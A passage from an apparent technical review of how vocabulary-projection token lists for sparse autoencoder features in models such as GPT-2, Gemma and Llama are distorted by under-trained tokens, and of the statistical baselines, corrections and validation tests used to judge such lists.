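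Geneticists have the same problem with genes that rise and fall together. Wu and Smyth (2012), in *Camera*, simulated data in which no gene responded to the treatment, but the 100 genes of one set had a correlation of 0.05 with each other. Four existing tests, which should have reported a false effect 1% of the time, did so 24–28% of the time. Wu and Smyth's own test corrects for this by multiplying the variance of the set's average by an inflation factor. *A comparative study of topology-based pathway enrichment analysis methods* gives the factor as

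VIF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the size of the set and ρ is the average correlation within it. For Wu and Smyth's simulation it is about 6. In the invented vocabulary, a rare token's vector has a shared part of length 4 and an individual part of length 3. The scores of two rare tokens therefore have a correlation of 16/25, or 0.64, over random directions. With 500 such tokens the factor is about 320, so the group's average score varies about 18 times as much as independence would imply.

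Subramanian and colleagues shuffle the patients' labels rather than the genes, because shuffling the genes destroys the correlations between them and can produce false positives. A feature has no patient labels to shuffle, so the equivalent is to replace its decoder direction with a random one, keep the output matrix intact and compute the projection in the same way.

In the invented vocabulary, about 27% of random directions have three or more rare tokens in their top 20. About one in thirty has only rare tokens in its top 20, so even that result would not be significant at the 1% level. The cosine between the decoder direction and the shared rare-token direction is a better measure, because it keeps rising after rare tokens have filled the top 20. In 768 dimensions, random cosines have a standard deviation of 0.036, so a cosine of 0.15 would occur by chance about once in 60,000 directions.

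Completely random directions are still a lenient comparison. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, so all the decoder directions in a layer may point slightly towards or away from the under-trained tokens, as the principal components on the Apollo Research dashboard do. A stricter comparison would use randomly weighted sums of the layer's decoder directions, rescaled to length 1. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar baseline in their search for neurons that recur across models, comparing each neuron with random mixtures of the neurons in a layer. If a feature stands out from completely random directions but not from such mixtures, its alignment with the under-trained tokens is typical of its layer.

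### A detection procedure

1. Build the reference set. For GPT-2, average the output vectors of the 13 bytes that UTF-8 never uses. Then rank all tokens by their cosine distance from this average, as Land and Bartolo do, and keep the closest 1%, about 500 tokens. Record how often each occurs in the autoencoder's training text.
2. Compute the shared rare-token direction: the average output vector of the reference set minus the average over the whole vocabulary.
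3. Project each feature's decoder direction. Count the reference tokens in the top 20 and in the bottom 20, and compute the direction's cosine with the shared rare-token direction.
4. Do the same for 100,000 random directions and for 100,000 random mixtures of the layer's decoder directions, with the same treatment of the final normalisation.
5. Convert each feature's cosine into a p-value for each comparison, correct for the number of features, and flag those that remain significant.
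6. For each flagged feature, check its firing rate and the text that activates it. Also run every reference token through the model on its own and see whether the feature fires.
7. Remove the feature wherever it fires and measure the change in the model's output. Compare this with the effect of removing a control feature.
8. Assign the feature to one of the four cases, or leave it undecided.

The reference set in step 1 is a compromise. In a test on OLMo, the tokens with the most extreme indicator values were all under-trained, but the indicator became less reliable further down the ranking. Few of GPT-2 XL's most suspicious tokens failed the prompting test, so most of a 1% set will be tokens that the model can still produce. An autoencoder cannot learn a feature for a token it was not trained on, so if the training counts show that the tokens on a feature's list never occurred, the list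 suggests a class effect or contamination. If the tokens did occur, the list might name the feature accurately.

Steps 2 and 3 also overlap. The reference tokens are in the set because they lie close together, so the cosine and the counts both measure how closely the feature aligns with that cluster and are not independent evidence.

Steps 3 to 5 will usually miss a dead feature with a random decoder direction, because it has no more rare tokens than other random directions. Anyone looking for junk features in general should therefore also run steps 6 and 7 on a sample of features that step 5 did not flag, starting with those that rarely fire.

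### Correcting for thousands of features

Each GPT-2 autoencoder has 24,576 features. A test with a false-positive rate of 0.001 would flag about 25 of them even if their associations with rare tokens were all due to chance. The simplest correction divides the acceptable overall error rate by the number of tests. For an overall rate of 5%, a feature would need a cosine of about 0.17, positive or negative, to be distinguished from random directions.

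That correction aims to avoid even one false positive. Subramanian and colleagues abandoned a similarly strict standard because it often left them with no results. They controlled the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false positives among the flagged results. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Cho and colleagues used for their removal experiments, is a common way to do this. It sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

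p_(k) ≤ qk/N

where q is the acceptable share of false positives. The k features with the smallest p-values are then significant.

This procedure can miss features if it uses too few random directions. If b of B random directions have a cosine at least as large as the feature's in absolute value, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). With 1,000 random directions, no p-value can be below about 0.001. At q = 5%, about 490 features would have to reach that minimum before any of them counted as significant. With 100,000 directions, five would be enough. The same random directions can be used for every feature, so increasing their number adds little computation.

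An alignment can pass the correction and still be unimportant. A cosine of 0.17 accounts for only 3% of a decoder direction's squared length, and the feature's entire effect may come from the other 97%.

### Firing rates and activating text

Unreliable features are somewhat more likely to have low firing rates. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), features that did not recur when researchers retrained the autoencoder from another random seed fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for features that did. Explanations of the unstable features also mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation more often. But both averages are far above the firing rate of a feature for a rare token, so no firing-rate cutoff separates junk features from rare-token features.

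High firing rates are no better as a criterion. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) examined the densest features in several autoencoders for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The top two were always the same. One fired on about 40% of tokens, mostly late in the text, and the other on about 35%, mostly early. Features that track position need not promote any particular token, so the top tokens on their lists may be incidental. Sun and colleagues also found dense features for position and parts of speech.

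The dashboards' text samples may not contain a very rare token. Running the reference tokens one at a time, as Dooms and Wilhelm did with the whole vocabulary, makes up for this. If the feature fires on one reference token and not on its neighbours, it may well be a feature for that token. If it fires on all of them, it may be responding to the input vector they share because GPT-2's embeddings are tied. If it fires on none of them, the result is less informative, since many layer 8 features fired on no single token in Dooms and Wilhelm's test.

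Coherent activating text shows that a feature responds to something, but not that the model uses it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. Quality measures, including automated interpretability scores, were broadly similar to those for trained transformers. A random transformer has learned nothing, so its features can only reflect patterns in the text and the architecture.

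### Removing the feature

The removal experiment needs a control because subtracting any vector changes the output somewhat. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, paired each feature they tested with a control feature from the same layer. The control fired at the same position and had a matched norm, but lacked a coherent token list. They compared how much each removal changed the logit of the feature's top token. In every layer they tested, the feature with the coherent list had the larger effect in at least 88% of pairs.

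Removing a rare-token feature lowers the rare tokens' logits almost by definition, so measuring that drop is not enough. The experiment should also measure how much the probabilities of all tokens change, across many passages where the feature fires.

Liu and Deng's coherence test would also need care. One of its three metrics is the similarity of the top tokens' embeddings, and a list of under-trained tokens would score high on it even if the tokens were unrelated in meaning.

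A further experiment could distinguish a feature that affects rare tokens as a class from a sound feature whose token list is contaminated with them. The experimenter would split the feature's decoder direction into a component along the shared rare-token direction and a remainder, then remove each part separately. If removing the remainder accounts for nearly all the change in the model's probabilities, the rare tokens are probably incidental. Nobody seems to have tried this on rare-token features.

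### Assigning a feature to a case

| Case | Where it fires | Scores | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature for a rare token or small family | on those tokens, or where they could come next | those tokens stand clear of other rare tokens | lowers their probability where they are plausible |
| Moves rare tokens as a class | on varied text | the reference set moves together, more than in the random mixtures | comes mainly from the shared component |
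| Sound feature, contaminated list | on text with a recognisable theme | the theme's tokens score high behind the rare ones | exceeds the control and comes mainly from the remainder |
| No function found | almost nowhere, or without a pattern | often no different from random directions | does not exceed the control |

Many features will not fit one row. A feature may act only through later layers, in which case its scores provide little evidence and the judgment has to rest on the removal experiment. Finding no function for a feature also doesn't show that it is junk, since another feature may take over when it is removed, or the test passages may not include the situation in which it matters.

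The closest published detector would miss most rare-token lists. Cho and colleagues select features whose best-matching token scores far above the second. Under-trained tokens have nearly identical output vectors, so one of them can almost never lead by that much. The number of features found also depends heavily on the thresholds, ranging in GPT-2 small from 7,171 single-token features under their loosest definition to 148 under the strictest. Any count of rare-token features should therefore come with its definition and the count that random directions would produce.

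In GPT-2, the layer 8 list with " RandomRedditor" would probably have reference tokens in all of its top ten places, but that alone would not rule out chance. Distinguishing a class effect from contamination would require the cosine, the comparison with random mixtures and the split removal. The procedure might not flag the layer 7 list of continuation bytes, because those bytes occur in ordinary text. If that list belongs to a feature for unfinished characters, the feature should fire partway through them, and removing it should make the correct next byte less probable.

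## Corrections that make token lists cleaner

There are two ways to clean up a token list. One keeps the scores and prints fewer tokens. The other computes new scores, which may describe the feature better or may describe a different direction that happens to have a tidier list. In the formulas below, v is a feature's decoder direction with length 1, u_t is the output vector of token t, and c is the average output vector. The plain score is s_t = v · u_t.

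### Leaving tokens out

The simplest correction is to choose a set H of unwanted tokens and skip them:

list = the ten tokens with the highest s_t among those not in H

One correction is to skip under-trained tokens when making the list. Other tokens then take their places, with their scores and relative order unchanged. An early analysis of features in a small Pythia model skipped several tokens that had unusually long output vectors, on the suspicion that Pythia's tokenizer never produced them.

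The filter also hides correct answers. If a feature represents a single rare token, the filter removes the token that should label it. If a feature moves rare tokens as a class, its list fills with ordinary words that it may hardly affect. For example, the layer 7 feature for continuation bytes would lose its entire positive list if H contained GPT-2's byte characters. A dashboard could reduce this problem by showing how many tokens it skipped and how high they ranked.

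Vector length is also a poor criterion for H. Some glitch tokens in GPT-2 have short vectors, and the reserved entries in GPT-OSS-120B are probably shorter than average, so a filter for long vectors would miss them. Training counts are a safer criterion where they exist.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses the same idea inside a search. Its method, ROTATE, looks for directions within a neuron's weight vector whose scores over the vocabulary have high kurtosis. Without correction, repeated searches find similar directions. Across 20 independent runs on each of 50 neurons in Gemma 2 2B, two runs on the same neuron typically shared about 15 of their top 20 tokens. ROTATE therefore masks tokens between searches. Subtracting each direction after finding it would also prevent repeats, but it would change the weight vector's geometry, which masking preserves. The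 method takes separate steps to avoid glitch tokens, which a search for high kurtosis would not exclude.

### Applying the model's own final step

The correction with the strongest justification is to treat v as the model would treat it:

s_t = u_t · (γ ⊙ (v − v̄))

Here v̄ is the mean of v's entries and γ is the learned scale of the final normalisation. For Gemma, which skips the centring, v̄ drops out. The formula includes the centring and scale that a plain projection omits, but not the shift β. It preserves the order of the direct effects, but the list may become harder to read, as it did for several of Hollowell's emotion vectors. The correction also doesn't account for the layers that still have to run, which learned translators for each layer try to do.

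Centring the output vectors (replacing each u_t with u_t − c) does not change the order of an ordinary token list. It matters only when a later step uses the lengths or directions of the vectors themselves, as cosines and singular value decompositions do.

Very short vectors need a different correction if the full normalisation, with its ε and β, is part of the projection. Katz and colleagues rescale the vector first, and call the result the normalized logit lens:

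s_t = norm(v / ‖v‖) · u_t

Once the vector is rescaled to length 1, β no longer dominates it. Katz and colleagues tried this on the gradients that would make GPT-2 XL complete "Pikachu is a type of" with "music" instead of "Pokémon". Training subtracts gradients, so the new answer should appear at the bottom of a list. Before rescaling, the later-layer lists for the prompt's first token mostly had "in" at the top and an unreadable character at the bottom, which is the list β produces. After rescaling, "music" or "Music" was at the bottom in most of these layers. Rescaling did not remove rare tokens, though. At three middle layers the top entry was now a token ending in "Unfocused", presumably " guiActiveUnfocused".

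Rescaling also hides how short the original vector was. Those short gradients would barely have changed the model, and Katz and colleagues showed this by colouring each cell according to the gradient's original length. A token list for a weak feature should likewise include the size of the feature's typical contribution.

### Ranking by cosine

Dividing by the length of each output vector removes the advantage that long vectors have:

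cos_t = v · (u_t − c) / ‖u_t − c‖

In the invented vocabulary from earlier, ranking by cosine cuts the share of random directions whose top ten tokens are mostly rare from about one in seven to about one in 500. The share doesn't fall to zero because the rare tokens still have a direction in common, so their scores rise and fall together.

However, cosine measures only how closely a token's output vector aligns with the feature's direction, while the feature's effect on the token's logit also depends on the vector's length. If two tokens have the same cosine and one has an output vector twice as long, the feature changes that token's logit twice as much, relative to the vocabulary's average. Cosine also gives full weight to tokens very close to the centroid c, even if their small offsets from it are mostly noise. In a model whose under-trained tokens have short offsets, ranking by cosine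 can push those tokens up the list.

Without centring, the cosine includes the term v · c / ‖u_t‖, which differs from token to token. If v · c is positive, this term raises the cosine most for tokens with short vectors.

### Watkins's ratio

Watkins (2024), in *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists*, proposed a correction aimed at tokens near the centroid. Watkins, who had earlier described glitch tokens with Rumbelow, noticed that lists of the 100 tokens closest to a given vector kept returning almost the same tokens in almost the same order. These were the tokens closest to the centroid. Watkins therefore ranked tokens by

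R_t = (1 − cos(q, u_t))^p / (1 − cos(c, u_t))

and listed the 100 with the smallest values. The numerator is the token's cosine distance from q, a vector built from the feature. The denominator is its cosine distance from the centroid, which is small for the unwanted tokens and so makes their ratio large. Raising the exponent p above 1 gives closeness to the feature more weight.

The tool can build q from the feature's encoder or decoder direction. By default, it multiplies this direction by 3.8 and adds the centroid. In Gemma-2B, a token is roughly 3.8 from the centroid, so q is about where a token's vector might be. The user can also mix in the first principal component of the embeddings.

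Watkins attributed the repetitive lists to a quirk of high-dimensional geometry that affects any vector. This can't be right for every vector, because cos(−q, u_t) = −cos(q, u_t), so the tokens closest to q are the furthest from −q. The pattern makes sense for vectors with a large centroid component, which token vectors often have. The default setting adds the centroid to a decoder direction, so it may help create the problem that the denominator then corrects.

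Watkins tried the ratio on autoencoders with 16,384 features each, for four layers of Gemma-2B. It worked best for features that fire on a particular word or sequence of letters. Two features in layer 0 gave clearly relevant lists, and one in layer 10 gave a partly relevant one. A layer 12 feature for mental images and insights also gave relevant tokens after some experimentation. Encoder and decoder directions usually worked about equally well, but needed different scaling factors and exponents.

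Watkins acknowledges that the need to experiment with settings makes the method hard to automate. It also weakens the lists as evidence, because if someone adjusts the settings until the list matches what they already know a feature fires on, the match can't independently confirm the label. Choosing the settings on one group of features and testing them on another would avoid this.

The ratio also works poorly for tokens almost exactly at the centroid. Their denominator is close to zero, so they rank near the bottom for almost any feature, including one that represents them. Rumbelow and Watkins found glitch tokens in this region, so features for glitch tokens are among those the method is least likely to identify.

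### Removing the leading singular directions

The leading singular directions g_1, g_2 and so on are at the opposite end of the output matrix's singular value decomposition from the approximate null space: they are the perpendicular directions that the matrix stretches most. If w is the feature's direction after the centring and scaling described above, the correction is

P_k w = w − Σ_{i≤k} (g_i · w) g_i

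s_t = u_t · P_k w

For each removed direction, the correction subtracts (g_i · w)(g_i · u_t) from the token's score. This amount differs between tokens, so the order of the list can change. Cho, Sakai and colleagues found that only the first few principal components of the output matrix correlated strongly with token probability, which is a reason to expect the correction to reduce the influence of token frequency.

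Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, compared k = 0, 1, 4 and 8. They studied channels in a model's feed-forward layers rather than autoencoder features, but a channel, like a feature, has a direction it responds to and a direction it writes. They projected the written direction, took the 16 highest-scoring tokens, and calculated the median frequency rank of those tokens in their validation text, where rank 1 is the most frequent.

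From each layer they selected four sets of 16 channels. The core set had the largest inner products, positive or negative, between the direction a channel responds to and the direction it writes. The amplifying set had the largest positive ones. The other two sets were channels with written directions about as long as the core's, and channels chosen at random. With no directions removed, the median ranks were:

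| Model | Core | Amplifying | Matched length | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, 405M parameters | 9,249 | 12,159 | 11,033 | 11,286 |
| Small, 124M, context of 1,024 tokens | 7,843 | 12,275 | 10,708 | 9,972 |
| Small, 124M, context of 256 tokens | 9,450 | 13,158 | 11,248 | 10,852 |
| Tiny, 29M | 1,341 | 1,063 | 891 | 2,359 |

In the medium and small models, the core channels promoted tokens that were more frequent than those promoted by the other three sets. In the tiny model, two of the other sets promoted more frequent tokens than the core did. When Oh and colleagues removed a few leading directions in the medium model, the gap between the core and the other sets narrowed, so part of the gap came from those directions.

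A correction can change a token list while leaving the vector's direction almost unchanged. Removing one direction left the median channel in every set with at least 99.9% of its length. A vector that keeps 99.9% of its length has a component of only about 0.045 along the removed direction, which is close to the alignment of 0.04 that was enough to fill half of a top ten with rare tokens in the invented vocabulary.

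Strong preferences for common tokens were rare even before the correction. Oh and colleagues looked for channels that promoted mostly function words or punctuation while suppressing much rarer tokens. Only two of the medium model's 1,152 core channels qualified, as did three channels from the other sets combined. When language models classified the uncorrected lists, 45% of core channels and 43% of random ones promoted mainly word pieces. Lists of word pieces are therefore common in these models and do not by themselves indicate a fault.

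The comparison measures how frequent the listed tokens are, not whether removing eight directions makes a list describe a channel better. The correction can also add rare tokens to a list. If a vector points slightly towards common tokens, that component pushes rare tokens down the list, so removing it moves them up.

*Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports a similar result from filtering vectors that represent whole texts. For one text, the unfiltered list from a Llama model consisted of "the", "a", "in", "that" and punctuation. The filtered list included "activations", "viewpoints" and "representations", but also "ambre" and "sole".

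Removing the shared rare-token direction targets rare tokens more precisely than removing the leading singular directions. Land and Bartolo's test still identified under-trained tokens after they removed the first principal component, so that component is not the same as the rare-token direction. Either correction would hide the effect of a feature whose function is to move rare tokens as a class.

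### Which singular directions matter for prediction

Removing the leading directions would be harmless if they had little effect on the model's predictions. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) measured this effect in ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. Xu sorted the singular directions into twenty equal-sized bands and replaced the final state's component in one band with its average. For comparison, Xu did the same in random subspaces.

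Two quantities show why the size of a change in the logits can be misleading. Let δ_t be the change in token t's logit, p_t its probability and V the number of tokens. Then

D = (1/V) Σ_{t<t′} (δ_t − δ_t′)²

F = ½ Σ_{t<t′} p_t p_t′ (δ_t − δ_t′)²

D measures how far the logits move and weights every pair of tokens equally. F approximates the change in the predicted distribution, so it depends almost entirely on the likely tokens. Suppose a model gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of one half each. Raising one logit by a small amount ε and lowering the other by ε gives D = 2ε² and F = ε²/2. The same change to the logits of two very unlikely tokens gives the same D, but F is almost zero.

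The band with the smallest singular values moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but on average it affected predictions several times as much. This is because the model's most likely next tokens often differ from each other along these directions, even though the vocabulary as a whole hardly does. The effect varied a lot between documents. Per unit of D, the band's effect was larger than the random one in 83–93% of documents, depending on the model, but its total effect was larger in only 47–68%.

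In most other bands, including those at the top, the effect per unit of D stayed within about a factor of two of random. But the top band moves the logits so far that its total effect still matters, so removing the leading directions from a token list leaves out part of what the feature does. Xu raises the possibility that these directions exclude implausible tokens, but the data don't establish it. If it is true, the correction would remove the component that shows whether a feature makes rare tokens more or less plausible.

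Xu held the divisor fixed and still found large effects, so small singular directions can also change predictions directly. This also complicates the earlier account, in which dense features write into the approximate null space and affect entropy through the divisor. Some of these features might help to choose between two likely words, even if their scores for both words are too small to put either in the top ten. This is a conjecture, because Xu changed final states and did not test individual features.

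### The same feature under three corrections

A hypothetical feature shows how much the choice of correction matters. Its decoder direction is v = (0.28, 0.96), where the second coordinate represents the feature's theme, ships and harbours. In this example, the centroid and the leading singular direction of the whole vocabulary both lie along the first coordinate, and the final normalisation changes nothing. For simplicity, the cosine is uncentred, and the ratio uses p = 1 and q = v.

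| Token | Output vector | Plain score | Cosine | Leading direction removed | Watkins's ratio (lowest is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "qzx", a rare token | (6, 0.5) | 2.16 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 186 |
| "harbour" | (−1, 2) | 1.64 | 0.73 | 1.92 | 0.18 |
| "port" | (0, 1) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| "the" | (−2, 1.5) | 0.88 | 0.35 | 1.44 | 0.36 |

The plain score puts "qzx" first. Cosine and Watkins's ratio both put "port" first but put different tokens last. Removing the leading direction puts "harbour" first and moves "the" from last place to second.

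All three corrections make the theme easier to see, but only the plain score gives the feature's direct effect on the logits, and the feature does raise "qzx" the most. If "qzx" has almost no probability, this hardly matters, and a reader may reasonably prefer to see the theme. Leaving "qzx" out would give "harbour", "port" and "the", in that order and with their original scores. Removing the leading direction gives the list for a different vector, (0, 0.96), and "the" is second because of that change. Anyone who publishes such a list should give the corrected vector's cosine with the original and print the uncorrected list beside it.

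### Training features to lie near tokens

Instead of correcting the list afterwards, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, change the autoencoder's training so that its features point towards tokens. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who wrote the survey cited earlier.) For each decoder direction d_i, their method finds the token whose input vector e_t has the highest cosine with it:

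a_i = max over t of cos(d_i, e_t)

That token becomes the feature's name, and a_i is its alignment score. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² − λ × (average of a_i over all features)

so it rewards features for lying close to some token. The token vectors stay fixed, and a feature's nearest token can change as training proceeds. In the experiments, each autoencoder had as many features as the model had tokens and kept the 32 largest activations.

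In GPT-2 small, between 89% and 94% of features in layers 0 to 10 reached the 0.8 cutoff for alignment, as did 68.5% in layer 11. Most features of a standard autoencoder scored between 0.1 and 0.2, and none reached the cutoff. In Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang and colleagues needed a λ fifty times as large. With that value, 92.8% of features in layer 0 were aligned, but fewer were in layer 15, and alignment in the final layer was limited and unstable.

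Autoencoders with and without the extra term reconstructed activations equally well, explaining 96.5% of the variance in GPT-2 small and 93.1% in Llama. By contrast, forcing every decoder direction to equal a token vector made reconstruction in GPT-2 worse on average than always predicting the mean activation. Many features shared a name. The aligned features in GPT-2 used only 53–56% of the vocabulary, so there were roughly five features for every three names.

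An alignment score near 1 mainly shows that the extra loss term worked. It does not show that the name is right, because the loss rewards closeness to a token whether or not the feature responds to that token or promotes it. Zhang and colleagues describe the name as a starting point for inspection and say that activating text or interventions are needed to establish what the feature does.

They do show that some aligned features are active and aptly named. For the sentence "The cafe is located on Baker Street, just around the corner from the avenue", features named "located", "Street" and "corner" were active in early and middle layers of GPT-2. At each position they displayed the aligned feature whose activation was furthest above its average for the sentence, so the examples don't show what share of aligned features are active and aptly named.

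Features that rarely fire may account for part of the high alignment rate. The reward averages over all features, including any that never fire, which can align with a token without affecting reconstruction. With GPT-2's λ of 0.0001, aligning every feature perfectly would lower the loss by only about 0.0001, while the squared error averaged 2.04 per coordinate. A feature that is important for reconstruction could therefore align with a token only if this barely raised the squared error, perhaps because other features could compensate. Recomputing the alignment rate with each feature weighted by how often it fires would show how much rarely firing features contribute to it.

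The method could also make a rare-token name look more trustworthy than it is. If a random decoder direction lies nearest to an under-trained token, the extra term pulls it closer and turns a chance match into a score near 1. In untied models, an input vector that has shrunk almost to zero can also attract features as strongly as any other, because cosine ignores length. The name in those models comes from the input side, so it may not match the tokens the feature promotes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that output vectors may be better anchors for later layers, but have not tested this.

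## Tests of token-list labels against what features respond to and cause

A label can be right about what makes a feature fire but wrong about how it affects the model's output, or the reverse. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on text about business and finance, especially competition, and promotes the concept of war when active. The activating text alone would suggest the label "business competition" and the token list alone would suggest "war", but together they suggest a feature for phrases like "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

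Suppose a feature adds 1.5 to the logit of "war" in a news report on a takeover. After "bidding", where the model gives "war" a probability of 0.05, this raises the probability to about 0.19. After "the chief executive", where the probability might be 0.00001, it rises only to about 0.000045. The token list correctly identifies the word, but only the activating text shows where the effect is large enough to matter. The label "war" would also mislead anyone searching for text that activates the feature, because the feature might not activate at all in a history of the Crimean War.

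### Three kinds of description and two tests

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested about 12,000 autoencoder features and neurons from four models. For each one, a language model (GPT-4o mini) wrote descriptions from three kinds of evidence:

- *Activating text.* The explainer sees the five passages that activate the feature most, with the activation at each token. For most features, the researchers used existing descriptions of this kind from Neuronpedia.
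- *Vocabulary projection.* The explainer sees the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens, computed with the model's final normalisation.
- *Logit changes.* The researchers force the feature to a high activation on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each and average the change in every token's logit. The explainer sees the 20 tokens at each end. Unlike a projection, this includes the feature's indirect effect through later layers.

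The input test checks whether a description identifies what activates the feature. Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The researchers record the feature's highest activation in each sentence. The description passes if the average is higher for the first five sentences than for the second five.

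The output test checks whether the description matches what the feature causes. The researchers have the model continue three short openings, such as "I think", with the feature forced to each of four values, two positive and two negative, which produces twelve texts. They choose the values so that each changes the model's next-token distribution by a set amount. They do the same for two other features picked at random. A judge (again GPT-4o mini) then reads the description and picks the set of texts that fits it, which random guessing would get right one time in three.

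The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed. "Feed-forward" features come from autoencoders trained on the output of the model's feed-forward layers, and the last row is for individual neurons. The 95% intervals extend one to three points either way.

| Features | Input test: activating text | Input test: token list | Input test: logit changes | Output test: activating text | Output test: token list | Output test: logit changes |
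|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, feed-forward | 50.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream | 30.3 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, feed-forward | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-2 small, feed-forward | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 |
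| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 85.6 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 |

Activating text gave the best descriptions on the input test in every row. Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that the other two methods did better on the output test across all models and feature types, but their figures for token lists are mixed. Token lists clearly beat activating text for Gemma's residual-stream features and for the Llama neurons, but did 7.6 points worse for Llama's residual-stream features. In the other four rows, the intervals overlap.

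The output scores look lower once guessing is taken into account. If the judge either recognises the right set or guesses, the share it recognises is

q = (S − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3)

where S is the score as a fraction. For token lists, this gives 35% for Gemma's residual-stream features, 14% for GPT-2's and 6% for Gemma's feed-forward features. A failure does not prove that the label was wrong, because the generated texts are short and the judge may miss a subtle effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output test as fairly noisy. They did check the judge against three graduate students on 100 features, and the result supported using a model in their place.

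The input test's chance level depends on how often a feature activates. If a feature doesn't activate on any of the ten sentences, both averages are zero and the description fails, so a wrong description of a rarely active feature will almost always fail. A neuron has some activation on every sentence, so even a wrong description should pass about half the time. The 71.2% for token lists on Llama's neurons may therefore be less impressive than the 50.1% on Gemma's residual-stream features.

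Both tests could also misjudge rare-token features. A description such as "usernames from internet forums" might be accurate for a feature that fires only on " TheNitromeFan", but it would fail the input test unless Gemini wrote that exact name. In the output test, the researchers amplify each feature until it changes the output by a set amount, however weak its normal effect is. A feature that barely changes the probability of rare tokens at its usual strength might therefore produce them when amplified, and a label that mentions them would pass.

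### Combining token lists with activating text

A pipeline can combine the two kinds of evidence by showing both to the explainer, or by writing separate descriptions and joining them. For Gemma's residual-stream features, the results were:

| Evidence | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating text alone | 56.6 | 49.2 |
| Token list alone | 50.1 | 56.5 |
| Activating text and token list, shown together | 66.9 | 52.0 |
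| All three kinds, shown together | 66.6 | 64.9 |
| All three kinds, described separately and joined | 57.7 | 66.9 |

Showing the explainer both activating text and a token list raised the input score by ten points over activating text alone. But the output score was lower than with the token list alone, which suggests that the explainer relied more on the text. Explanations that seem to come from both kinds of evidence, like those on the Gemma 3 page on Neuronpedia, may therefore still mainly describe what activates the feature. Joining separate descriptions preserves what the token list adds, and it gave the highest output score.

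The combination also raised scores for GPT-2's residual-stream features, from 44.4 to 59.6 on the input test and from 44.1 to 47.2 on the output test. The input gain is surprisingly large, since token lists alone scored only 23.7. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that longer descriptions may do better on the input test because they give the sentence writer more chances to include a token that activates the feature, so some of the gain may come from length.

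The researchers compared the two kinds of label for 100 Gemma features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The descriptions from activating text and from the token list were similar for 41 features, and for another 23 the token list gave a broader version of the same concept. For the remaining 36, the two descriptions referred to different things. In 23 of these pairs, they described different aspects that made sense together. For example, the activating text for one feature suggested political events and milestones, while the token list suggested days, weeks and months. The other 13 pairs had no clear relation.

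### Encoder or decoder, input matrix or output matrix

A feature has an encoder direction and a decoder direction, and a model may have two token matrices, so there are four possible projections. Gur-Arieh and colleagues first compared all four on 140 features, using the input test. For Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder direction with the output matrix scored 27%, against 14% for the encoder direction with the same matrix. For GPT-2, the scores were 29% and 25%. The intervals are wide, from 12% to 50% for the GPT-2 decoder score, so this is weak evidence that the decoder direction is better. The result is somewhat surprising because the encoder direction determines when a feature fires.

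The researchers then kept the decoder direction and compared the output and input matrices on 700 features. The output matrix scored 41% and the input matrix 37% in Gemma. The corresponding scores were 14% and 12% in Llama, and 20% and 13% in GPT-2. All three pairs of intervals overlap. Gemma and GPT-2 have tied embeddings, so their two matrices are the same unless software alters one. TransformerLens, which the researchers used, alters the output matrix by default. The differences in these two models must therefore come from such processing or from chance variation in the descriptions and test sentences. Only Llama's two matrices were learned separately, and their scores differed by two points.

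### Inputs that activate "dead" features

Token lists can also help find text that activates a feature nobody has seen fire. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia's data classed as dead. They used the features' token lists and logit changes to produce two kinds of prompt: sentences that Gemini wrote to fit the features' descriptions, and sequences of up to 32 of the listed tokens. They used tokens from both ends of the lists. At least one prompt activated 62% of the residual-stream features (491) and 9.1% of the feed-forward features (85).

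One of these features, in layer 23, has a token list about games and players. It activated on a phrase about player agency and branching narratives. When the researchers amplified it, the model wrote about game updates, game balance and looking for people to play with. The feature has a recognisable trigger and effect, which its dashboard did not show.

For 423 of the 576 features, the prompt that worked was just a start marker followed by one listed token. Some of these features may respond to tokens too rare to appear in Neuronpedia's sample. But the experiment included no comparison with the same number of random tokens, so it doesn't show how much the lists helped. A single token after a start marker is also an unusual input, so a feature that fires on it might never fire in ordinary text.

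### Choosing features for steering

Steering provides a more practical test, because anyone who amplifies a feature to make a model write about a topic needs to know what the feature causes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature an input score and an output score, both based on the 20 highest-scoring tokens in its vocabulary projection. Call this list ℓ. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are in ℓ:

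S_in = (number of top activating tokens in ℓ) / (number of top activating tokens)

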